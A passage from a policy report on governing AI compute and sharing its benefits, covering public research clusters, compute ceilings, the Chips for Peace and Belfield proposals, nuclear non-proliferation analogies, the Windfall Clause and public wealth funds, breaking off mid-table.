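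NSF has largely given up on matching the computing power of the biggest companies. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official quoted in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*, expects the agency to be "priced out" of the very highest end of computing. It aims to give many researchers access one level below that, because new ideas often come from outside the largest laboratories. She adds that this level must stay within "shooting distance" of the frontier, or researchers will have no way to develop a tested idea further. This is a sensible goal for a science agency, but it requires continued funding for upgrades, since without them a cluster that is one level down today will be several levels down in three years.

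The EU's gigafactory rules show how its goals of competitiveness and independence can conflict. An EU-controlled company must lead each project, and the site's core data must stay in the EU. But a site of this size needs large customers to be profitable, so the tender allows global cloud companies to use some of the capacity to run their own services, free of many of the sovereignty conditions. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, points out that these are likely to include the same companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also argues that by building huge sites ahead of demand, the EU is pushing European AI towards methods that need such sites.

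Bidders must have a plan to attract more European customers over time, which may ease the problem if they can find them. Dependence on American chips will last longer. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give consortia access to hardware, and the tender only encourages European chips in the second phase. A European government could control the building and the data but still depend on US export policy for replacement chips.

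### Public clusters under a national ceiling

No current ceiling applies to these programmes, but the proposals in earlier sections would affect them very differently. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a Playground award would be too small to need approval for training. A training run that used a whole Fast Lane award would need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors, and one that used the largest European award would be illegal because it would exceed three times the limit. A national limit of 10^26 FLOP per run would affect only a user who occupied most of a gigafactory for weeks.

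A government that caps its country's total compute must decide whether public chips count towards the cap. Suppose the cap is 1 million H100-equivalents and the government runs a cluster of 40,000. If the cluster is exempt, the country can have 1.04 million, 4 per cent more than the official cap. If the government instead reserves 40,000 within the cap, private companies are left with 960,000. Researchers get the same cluster either way, but reserving a share makes permits scarcer for companies, so a government will be tempted to choose the exemption, even though it weakens the cap. If the cluster's operator had to buy permits at auction, it would compete for them with the companies the cluster was meant to counterbalance.

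If a rule limited what share of a company's compute could go to capability research, a company at its limit might apply for public computing time or fund a university group that has some. To close this loophole, the rule would have to count the company's research wherever it takes place. Public clusters may be good at enforcing this because they already ask applicants what they plan to do. The gigafactory tender requires operators to screen users of the whole site, including those who come through a cloud company, and a public body will monitor who they are. But this screening looks for foreign threats to European interests, so operators would have to add checks on the size and purpose of training runs.

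The strongest argument for exempting safety research from a compute ceiling is that the ceiling is often meant to give that research more time. Safety researchers would get less done in that time if the ceiling restricted them too. Researchers outside the large companies already have less compute, and permit prices would widen the gap. Some experiments also need powerful models, since a method for detecting deception in a small model may fail in a large one.

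However, a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a university trains it for a good purpose. It may be less safe there, because many academic clusters were built for open collaboration and would be hard to secure against a determined thief. An exemption would also give everyone a reason to describe their work as safety research, and Lifland and colleagues found the boundary between safety research and other work hard to audit even inside a few companies.

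Exempting safety researchers from limits on total compute, but not from the limit on the size of a single run, would resolve much of the disagreement. They could then receive free permits or reserved time to test existing models, look inside them and train small ones. They could not study models larger than the ceiling allows. People who fear what such models might do see that as the purpose of the ceiling, but those who think researchers can only learn to control advanced systems by building them would consider it a serious loss.

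## Chips in exchange for restraint: the Chips for Peace proposal

Even a government that builds its own cluster usually has to buy the chips from American companies. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, proposed a bargain based on this dependence. Countries that regulate their most advanced AI developers would get access to chips and a share of the gains from AI, while the United States and its allies would withhold chips from countries that refuse. The name comes from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to international programmes to promote nuclear energy while limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

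### The three commitments

Members would first commit to regulating any frontier AI system that a company develops or releases on their territory. These systems would have to meet common safety standards, which would cover only catastrophic risks. The standards would depend on what a model can do, and O'Keefe proposes no ceiling on compute. Models with dangerous capabilities would need safeguards before release, and in some cases stricter limits, while other models would remain under ordinary national law. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

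The second commitment is to share the benefits. Countries that gain most from AI would have to pay for programmes that help other members, especially poorer ones. The help could be computing capacity for running finished models, support for building local skills and infrastructure, subsidised access to models, or cash. O'Keefe leaves the choice open but wants the recipients to lead in making it, partly because China may offer them technology with fewer conditions.

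Finally, members would coordinate to keep non-members from obtaining dangerous AI. They would extend today's export controls on chips to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of high-risk models, and require developers to protect those weights from theft. O'Keefe expects this coordination to resemble CoCom at first, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

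Each commitment makes the others easier to keep. Sharing the benefits compensates members for the cost of regulation. Export controls stop a country from staying outside and undercutting members by attracting developers with lax rules. Regulation makes it safer to sell chips to a member, because its government watches how developers use them. A country that joins therefore gets chips, a share of the gains, some protection from accidents in other member countries, and a say in the standards.

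O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. A central organisation would instead publish standards, and each government would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts and other members would check the results, much as members of the Financial Action Task Force review each other's rules against money laundering. A country that failed to comply could be expelled and lose its chips.

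This system has a gap where governments develop AI themselves. O'Keefe thinks the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that is building a military model or protecting a national champion may not regulate strictly.

### Belfield's agency, treaty and partnership

Belfield gives international inspectors a larger role. His International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. It would check individual companies and computing clusters as well as national laws. The agency could grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, starting with shared methods for testing models and only later auditing data centres. Belfield expects this to be slow. The IAEA began work in 1957 but did not settle its model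 inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

Critics of the comparison with the IAEA say that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons but do not agree about the danger of AI, and that software is harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield replies that testing will produce evidence about the danger, and that training a frontier model requires large, expensive facilities even though the result is a file. His second answer works for the largest training runs but not for copying or adapting a finished model.

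A Secure Chips Agreement would back up the agency, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) backs up the IAEA. Members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Belfield would place the same condition on individual companies. A country that lost access could regain it by complying.

The agreement would need only a few founding members, because the supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These countries would have a reason to deny chips to a "compute haven", whose weak rules would attract AI developers as a tax haven's low taxes attract money. They would first set up a registry of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft.

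Belfield's third institution would train frontier models itself. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would pool their money and chips in one project. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared costs and received technology and contracts according to their contributions. He ranks this project above a private or purely national one for legitimacy, safety and preventing misuse, but last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he invites further research.

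The partnership would change what allies get for their restraint. In return for not building separate frontier models, they would help build a shared one. The United States would benefit from Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories, British and Canadian researchers and Scandinavian electricity, which gives allies bargaining power. Belfield suggests that they could threaten to combine these resources in a project of their own, though he considers such a project a distant second best for them, since several depend on American military protection.

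The proposals differ on whether China should take part. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies may join, but warns that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and did not join. MIRI's draft treaty would begin with an agreement between the United States and China.

### When a state would join

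A government deciding whether to join can compare what it would gain with what it would give up. It joins if

B + R > V.

B is the value of the benefits a country receives each year, V is the value of the AI training it gives up, and R is the value it places on the risk avoided only because it joined. A small country that expects the other members to restrain themselves will get most of the safety benefit without joining, so its R is close to zero. R is much larger for the United States or China, since either could make the whole agreement fail by refusing to join.

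Suppose members add a ceiling on training runs to O'Keefe's plan, and a country outside the agreement could train models with up to 10^26 FLOP. Each tenfold reduction below that level costs the country $3 billion a year in lost opportunities. The first reduction avoids risk that its government values at $1 billion a year, and each further reduction avoids half as much risk as the one before. These figures are illustrative.

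| Ceiling on training runs | Training given up (V) | Risk avoided (R) | Benefits must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 10^24 FLOP | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 10^23 FLOP | $9 billion | $1.75 billion | $7.25 billion |

The payment rises as the ceiling tightens because the country loses more from each step than its government thinks the added safety is worth. A government that shared MIRI's fears would estimate R to be far above V and join without any payment. Persuading governments of the danger can therefore substitute for paying them, and is likely cheaper if the evidence is good.

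If members cut the ceiling by two-thirds every year to offset algorithmic progress, each cut would cost the country in this example about another $1.4 billion a year, so a payment that was generous when it joined might soon be too small.

Export controls reduce the benefits needed to persuade a country to join, because they make staying outside worse. If a country could get only enough chips for runs of 10^25 FLOP without joining, a ceiling of 10^24 would cost it $3 billion instead of $6 billion. Its membership would also avoid less risk, worth $0.5 billion instead of $1.5 billion, so the benefits would have to exceed $2.5 billion instead of $4.5 billion. Smuggling, foreign data centres and Chinese chips all weaken this effect.

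### When a state would stay

A member can reconsider every year whether staying is worthwhile, so the timing of benefits matters as much as their size. Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP and the country receives $5 billion a year in benefits that stop if it leaves. If staying is worth $6.5 billion a year, including the value of the risk avoided, and leaving is worth $6 billion, the country stays.

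Now suppose the other members deliver five years of benefits at once, as $25 billion worth of chips that the country can keep. That is roughly 800,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Under the same assumptions as the earlier chip allocations, they could perform about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The country has no further benefits to lose, and it can train far larger models than before it joined. By the same rule of $3 billion for each factor of ten, leaving is worth more than $10 billion a year. Leaving would also create more risk, but the country would leave even if its government counted that risk as a $4.5 billion loss, three times the previous figure.

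O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a country abandon the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights. Weights would be especially hard to recover, because a government could copy them before anyone asked for them back. A country that left would also keep its skilled engineers, although they could not train a large model without chips.

The reverse risk is that the other members stop providing benefits once a country has dismantled its AI programme. Members could reduce both risks by exchanging benefits for restraint in small steps, so that neither side ever gave much more than it had received.

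### What the nuclear bargain achieved

The NPT of 1968 set up a similar exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV guaranteed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty also restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries that do not accept safeguards. The IAEA carries out the inspections and also helps countries use nuclear technology.

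Almost every country has joined the NPT, and Belfield counts 178 members of the IAEA. This suggests that governments found the terms acceptable, but it does not show that access to nuclear technology persuaded them to forgo nuclear weapons, because many may never have wanted them. Researchers have studied the narrower question of whether civil nuclear assistance makes a country more or less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

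Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to begin weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. This held even for help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. His dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, attributes this to the scientific knowledge and nuclear bureaucracy that assistance creates, which make a government more willing to start a weapons programme.

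India, one of Fuhrmann's case studies, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined aid from the IAEA itself in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, a 2014 quantitative study. They found that countries receiving its technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle (preparing and reprocessing reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). IAEA aid is the closest precedent for Belfield's agency, which would also assist the countries it inspects.

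Neither result proves that the help caused the weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for nuclear training and equipment, so the wish for weapons could explain both the help and the programme. Researchers also disagree about which kinds of help are dangerous. Matthew Kroenig, who replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), has linked the spread of weapons to sensitive assistance, such as help with enriching uranium, while Fuhrmann argues that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

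Nicholas Miller instead looked at whether a country had a power reactor operating or under construction. Using yearly data on countries from 1954 to 2000, he found that those with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries already pursuing weapons, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire them.

Miller's historical tables support the same point. Seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, and twelve started before they had begun building a power reactor. Of the 33 countries that began a nuclear energy programme without first pursuing weapons, only five pursued them later. Miller questions some of those five cases. Iran, for example, had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons programme began.

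Miller acknowledges that reactors give a country skills and materials useful for weapons, but he argues that politics offsets this advantage in two ways. First, a declared energy programme attracts inspectors and spies, who may find a hidden weapons programme. In the 1970s the United States stopped or restricted planned exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Second, a country with reactors has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. He calls his evidence for these two mechanisms preliminary.

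Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measure different things. A training course or small research reactor may give a country relevant skills without much supervision, while a commercial power station brings inspectors and a long-term need for foreign fuel. If so, suppliers can make assistance less dangerous by requiring supervision and keeping the recipient dependent on them. For AI, this would favour large monitored data centres over small clusters that nobody checks.

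### How chips differ from reactors

To build a bomb, a country with a civilian power reactor also needs a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, and inspectors have a chance to notice that plant. A data centre full of AI chips may need no comparable addition, because the same chips can run models for hospitals one month and train a forbidden model the next.

Chips also need no foreign fuel, but Belfield argues that suppliers would keep their influence because chips quickly become outdated. If the compute behind leading models continues to double every six months, a cluster that can match the frontier today will have only a sixteenth of the necessary compute in two years. Being cut off from new chips is therefore a serious threat to a country that wants to compete with the best developers, but it does much less to stop a country from breaking a fixed compute ceiling.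 At 40 per cent of peak speed, 800,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour, and could still do so for as long as they worked.

O'Keefe points out that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. This gives suppliers more leverage, because a country that loses access to chips loses much more than the ability to train frontier models. But universities and ordinary businesses would also suffer for their government's decision, and suppliers might hesitate to impose a penalty that would lose them customers.

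A government that intended to cheat might do so outside its declared facilities. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and expected that any such programme would depend on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret, and by 1991 was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. Inspectors who concentrated on a country's declared data centres could similarly miss a cluster of smuggled chips.

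### Hosted and revocable compute

Instead of handing over chips, members could give recipients remote access to a data centre in another country. If a recipient broke the rules or left the agreement, the host could end its access the same day. The host could also watch for large training runs.

Belfield discusses several ways to keep control of chips after export. Chips could need a regularly renewed digital certificate from the supplier and slow down or stop without it. Several countries could share control, so that a frontier run would start only if all of them approved. Limits on the connections between chips would prevent large training runs, as in MIRI's draft treaty. Suppliers could also check a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to respond to a signal.

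O'Keefe says nobody yet knows how well such features would withstand a well-resourced opponent. Hosting abroad is therefore safer for now, but it puts most of the construction work and technical jobs in the host country, and poorer members may regard these as a large part of the benefit.

Revocable benefits are also worth less to the recipient, because the host might cut them off for reasons unrelated to AI. The country in the earlier example gives up training worth $6 billion and values the avoided risk at $1.5 billion. If it sees a one-in-four chance that a trade dispute will end its access in any given year, an offer of $5 billion is worth only $3.75 billion to it. Adding the avoided risk brings the total to $5.25 billion, so the country stays out. To persuade it, the offer would have to exceed $6 billion instead of $4.5 billion.

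This fear is reasonable while American officials set licence conditions alone and treat chips as part of wider trade negotiations. Members could reduce it by spreading the hosted capacity across several countries, or by requiring a vote before anyone cut off a recipient. Either would slow punishment and give a violator more time to finish a forbidden run. Members could avoid most of that danger by letting the host suspend large training jobs immediately while they voted on whether to cut off the rest of the recipient's access.

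Data centres in the recipient's own territory are a compromise. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States continue to develop secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. These give the recipient buildings, jobs and nearby computing capacity. But a government that broke with Washington could seize the chips, and suppliers could then revoke access only to the extent that they could disable the chips remotely.

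### Whether the bargain entrenches the leaders

Belfield acknowledges that a Secure Chips Agreement could attract the same criticism as the NPT, that it divides the world into countries that are allowed a dangerous capability and countries that are not. He expects large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent limits on their access.

Unlike the NPT, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, O'Keefe's plan would not formally divide its members into two classes. The safety standards in Chips for Peace would apply to American developers as much as to anyone else's. In practice, equal rules would still favour the countries that already have frontier companies. Their experts would probably contribute most to the standards, and their governments would control the supply of chips to everybody else. To counter this, O'Keefe proposes giving likely recipients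 a strong voice in designing the whole agreement from the start, and adopting procedures that restrain the most powerful members.

American advice on chip policy shows how hard that restraint might be to accept. CNAS wants safeguards to keep the Gulf countries from overtaking the United States in AI compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, recommended sorting countries into tiers, treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland more favourably than the Biden rule had, and using chips to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". Such deals could include safety commitments, but a country that can get chips by siding with Washington has less reason to regulate its AI developers. A neutral country that regulates its developers carefully may also receive fewer chips than an ally that does not.

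Belfield also replies that critics should compare his agreement with existing export controls, which in 2024 denied China advanced chips without offering it a way to regain them. An agreement with clear conditions would at least offer a way. This reply is weaker now that the United States has opened a legal route for H200 sales, because China can apply for those chips without promising any restraint in developing AI.

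The participation test is also unfair because it bases a country's payment for joining on the training the country could otherwise do. The United Arab Emirates, which has money and data centres, could demand a great deal. A poor country with no prospect of training a frontier model gives up almost nothing, so it would join for a very small payment. If members paid each country only enough to make it join, most of the money would go to countries that were already rich or powerful, but O'Keefe wants the benefits to reach poorer members above all. Those members would need a share based on something other than bargaining power, such as population or income.

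## Sharing money and model access: windfall commitments, public funds and international schemes

Payments for restraint would go mainly to countries that could otherwise build powerful AI, but most proposals for sharing the gains from AI would also include countries with no bargaining power. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) surveys these proposals for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

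Some supporters of benefit sharing want it to speed up growth and improve public services in poorer countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and markets may be slow to bring them AI because about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. AI could even make some countries poorer by automating the labour-intensive work in which they now compete.

Other supporters care more about technological self-determination, which is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. A government might get excellent medical software from abroad and still object to having no say in how it works or what it will cost next year.

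Governments of leading AI countries often want something in return for sharing, such as customers for their companies, diplomatic support or, as in Chips for Peace, restraint. They may also share to protect themselves. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. Sharing AI tools that stop cyberattacks or detect epidemics could also protect the country that shares them.

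A government that wants influence will prefer to share benefits it can later withdraw, even if recipients seeking self-determination would rather have ones they can keep. The kind of sharing may also affect competition between countries. A country that expects part of the winner's gains has less reason to race, but Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap and encourages a country that had given up to start racing again.

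### Resources, model access and money

A donor can share the compute, data, training methods and skilled people that developers need to build AI. Compute is especially flexible, since the recipient can use it to train a new model, adapt an old one or run someone else's. The recipient controls any chips the donor ships, but the host keeps control of cloud time. Nobody can take back knowledge of training methods, but it is of little use without chips and engineers, and engineers can leave. Only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022.

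The main danger of sharing these resources is that someone will use them to build a harmful model. If sharing brings more developers to the frontier, they may also pressure one another to cut safety testing.

Sharing access to finished models avoids much of the cost of developing new ones. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription therefore cost at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest group of countries. Companies could charge less there, as streaming services do, although customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also subsidise access, much as donors subsidise vaccines for poorer countries. A company that runs the model itself can watch for misuse and cut off customers. If it publishes the weights instead, users can keep and modify the model, but the company loses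 that control.

Markets may widen access to models somewhat on their own. Dennis and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using leading models was falling quickly. Price cuts don't help people who are offline, however, and only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023. A donor that wants to add to what companies would do anyway might therefore achieve more by paying for electricity and internet connections than by subsidising subscriptions.

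Money gives recipients the most choice, since they can spend it on AI or on something they need more. It also raises the question of who within a country should receive it. Payments to a government may be lost to corruption, while payments that bypass the government let foreigners decide how to distribute resources inside another country. Donors may also not pay. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

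### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract that would bind AI companies to share their largest profits. A company could make this commitment before it knows whether it will ever earn such profits. Cullen O'Keefe, the paper's lead author, later wrote *Chips for Peace*.

The payment depends on a company's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to profits within its band. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the rates with a hypothetical company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both at 2010 prices).

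| Profit as a share of world output | Share given away | Company's profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would pay $488 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit. That would be about $700 each for 700 million very poor people but only $61 each for 8 billion people, so the clause would not pay for a worldwide basic income even at this level of profit.

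The proposal defines a windfall as profits above about 1 per cent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached that level. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to enter the lower band, where the payment rate is 1 per cent. The small payments in that band would let everyone practise before large sums were at stake, and would make it harder for a company to claim later that it had never meant to be bound.

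Because the trigger applies to each company separately, the total payment depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. One company earning 9 per cent of world output would give away about 1.6 per cent of world output. Ten companies each earning 0.9 per cent would make the same total profit but together give away only 0.08 per cent, a twentieth as much. Customers might benefit from competition between the ten, but the companies' shareholders would still receive an enormous sum and share very little of it. Much of the profit might also go to chip suppliers that had not signed the commitment.

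Signing is cheap while such profits seem remote. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1 per cent chance that a company will earn $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and reduce the value of future payments by 10 per cent for each year of delay. For a company signing in 2019, 41 years earlier, the expected cost is

$488 billion × 0.9^41 ÷ 0.1 × 1% ≈ $650 million.

Dividing by 0.1 converts the perpetual yearly payments into a single total. That total is about 60 per cent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. The comparison makes the clause look expensive because it sets the full cost of a permanent commitment against one year of donations.

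If the company instead had a 10 per cent chance of earning the same profits in ten years' time, the expected cost would be

$488 billion × 0.9^10 ÷ 0.1 × 10% ≈ $170 billion.

Few boards would commit to sharing windfall profits for the sake of a better reputation. The companies most likely to owe money are therefore the hardest to sign up, and this gets harder as their prospects improve. However, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a mathematical model of competing AI developers, suggests that in many scenarios companies would gain by joining.

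### Whether the promise would hold

American company directors must act in the company's interest, but courts judge their decisions by what they could reasonably expect at the time. Directors might therefore be able to defend signing a clause that later required the company to give away $488 billion. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, compare the clause with share options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. They were reasonable pay when granted because the company had been valued at only $100 million earlier that year. This argument would protect directors less if they signed the clause when a windfall was already likely.

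American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities, even when the charity gives nothing in return. Enforcement may be harder elsewhere. *England & Wales & Windfalls* compares English law with that of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, and finds several differences that could make a clause difficult to enforce in Britain.

To block the simplest forms of evasion, the contract could include the profits of every subsidiary, so that moving money within a group would not reduce what the company owed. It could also require a company that sold its AI business to a non-signatory to count the sale price as profit. Directors could not lawfully pay everything to shareholders first, because a company may pay dividends only from what remains after it has allowed for its debts.

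It is harder to stop a company from keeping its profits low through heavy spending on data centres or research, some of which it would have done anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest linking payments to the company's stock-market value instead, which managers cannot easily lower without angering shareholders. However, a company might then owe billions in a year when it made no profit.

The clause could also discourage useful investment. At a company in the 20 per cent band, it would cut a project's annual return from 12 per cent to 9.6 per cent. If investors wanted at least 10 per cent, the company would drop the project, and a competitor that had not signed might take it up. To avoid this, a signatory could give away shares instead of cash and raise money for new projects by selling other shares that have first claim on profits. The donated shares would carry no votes, so the company's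 owners would keep control of its AI.

A determined company might still refuse to pay. With profits equal to 2 per cent of world output, it could afford years of litigation and lobbying, and governments might depend on its technology.

OpenAI's early structure was a milder version of the same idea. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to a non-profit. According to press reports cited by Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI was planning by early 2025 to abandon this structure to attract investors. A contract with an outside body would be harder to change, because the company would need that body's consent.

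A tax is the obvious alternative. Governments can compel every company to pay, and elected politicians are more accountable than a charity's trustees. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better and suggest that a fair global tax could replace the clause. They defend the clause because companies could adopt it without waiting for a political majority, and because it could send money abroad, whereas governments spend most of their tax revenue at home. A government could still tax the remaining profits.

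### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund buys shares or other assets and uses the returns for the public. Unlike a Windfall Clause, it can pay out long before any company earns a windfall. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil income, held more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2020.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and other firms that use AI. Nicastro (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify where the money would come from, in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. OpenAI also recommended higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the richest people, which could pay for the fund.

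The source of the money determines how much a fund redistributes. If a government spends $100 billion on a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion, the sellers receive full value for their shares. The public gains only if the company does better than investors expected, and loses money if it does worse. If the company had to donate the shares instead, its existing owners would bear the cost. A Windfall Clause costs taxpayers nothing if AI profits are disappointing, but companies have to agree to it.

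Nicastro argues that governments should not manage more money because they have managed retirement money badly, and cites $1.48 trillion in state and local pension debt. That debt arose partly because governments promised pensions that their funds could not cover. A wealth fund that paid out only what it earned would avoid that problem, though politicians might still direct its investments towards favoured companies.

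Large stakes would be hard to acquire. Companies commonly use a "poison pill", a defence that dilutes a buyer's holding, to stop anyone from acquiring as little as 10 or 15 per cent of their shares without the board's approval. A government could force a sale, but in the United States it would probably have to pay compensation. Smaller stakes would still bring in dividends but give the public little control.

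OpenAI's fund would serve a country's own citizens, so an American version would do nothing for people in Kenya. Dennis and colleagues discuss an international version, an "AI Growth Bond", in which a group of governments would buy shares in companies throughout the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends across borders. The international fund would grow with the value of AI companies, and so probably with the disruption they caused. It would give less protection to workers displaced by AI if competition kept AI companies' profits low.

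### Paying an income or giving ownership

Epoch AI ranks redistribution schemes by how much control they give people over the machines that produce their income. A basic income, such as the permit-funded dividend in Plan A, gives people cash, and they influence companies only by voting for a government that taxes and regulates those companies. With a wealth fund, the government can also vote as a shareholder, and it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad, where a national tax might not reach it. Universal basic capital goes further by giving individuals the shares, so they can collect the dividends and cast the shareholder votes themselves.

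Epoch AI gives several reasons why a government might provide ownership directly, rather than a cash income that people could use to buy shares. Many people might save too little because they are used to living on wages and trust the state to look after them. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few rich people with armies of robots, a benefit that individuals would ignore when deciding whether to save. A large fund can also invest in private companies that do not accept small investors.

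How much this matters depends on whether governments would keep paying people whose work they no longer needed. Nearly all rich countries already make large payments to pensioners and disabled people, so welfare states do not seem to depend only on recipients' economic usefulness. But today's taxpayers expect to grow old and have relatives who need help. The owners of an automated economy might feel less connected to everybody else, especially people in other countries. The case for ownership is therefore stronger internationally, where recipients cannot vote out a government that stops paying.

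Public ownership of a fund does not determine who receives its income. Alaska's public fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's pays for public services. A fund for several countries would have to choose between these methods and agree on each country's share.

### The UN, China and other donors

International schemes have so far produced more principles than money. The UN's AI Advisory Body argued in 2024 for sharing benefits to support development and self-determination. That year, UN members also agreed in the Global Digital Compact to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues suggested using to negotiate benefit sharing. Many countries would welcome such a forum, since 118 had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while members of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, belonged to all seven.

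Dennis and colleagues also describe a global fund to which AI companies and leading AI countries would contribute. Unlike a forum, it could make grants for training, internet connections and uses of AI in health or farming. International health funds such as Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines, are a precedent. With a shared fund, donors would not each need to build their own aid programme, and companies might contribute more readily if their competitors did too.

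In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China made "shared benefits" one of three basic principles and promised developing countries help with AI infrastructure and access to AI products and services. Chinese companies also publish capable models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1. This benefit is unusually secure because a government that falls out with Beijing can keep using the copy it has. That government would still need chips to run the model, and it might have to wait for a Chinese company to release a better one.

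The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for training and wider access to AI through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Its export bank had authorised only about $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed about $100 million to AI projects in Africa. The payment in the Windfall Clause example is about five thousand times larger than either of these $100 million pledges. Dennis and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that no existing initiative was large or inclusive enough to count as a comprehensive global scheme.

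A framework from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative tries to combine the main aims. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, define benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three pillars:

- redistribution of economic gains
- technology transfer and capacity-building
- non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

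The pillars are easy to reconcile when a donor pays for a hospital or teaches programmers to use an existing model. They conflict when a country wants enough chips to train its own general-purpose model, because supplying those chips may both build the country's capacity and spread dangerous capabilities. The framework also covers what recipient countries need before they can use AI well.

### What $100 million would buy

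The table compares four ways to spend $100 million, the size of the American pledge. It uses the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, excluding buildings and electricity, and an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. Model credits are priced at $18 per person per month, an early-2025 example from Dennis and colleagues that covers a million input tokens and a million output tokens on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training estimates again assume 40 per cent of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

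| | What it buys | Largest training run | Whether the donor can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3,200 H100s | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | Only by disabling the chips remotely |
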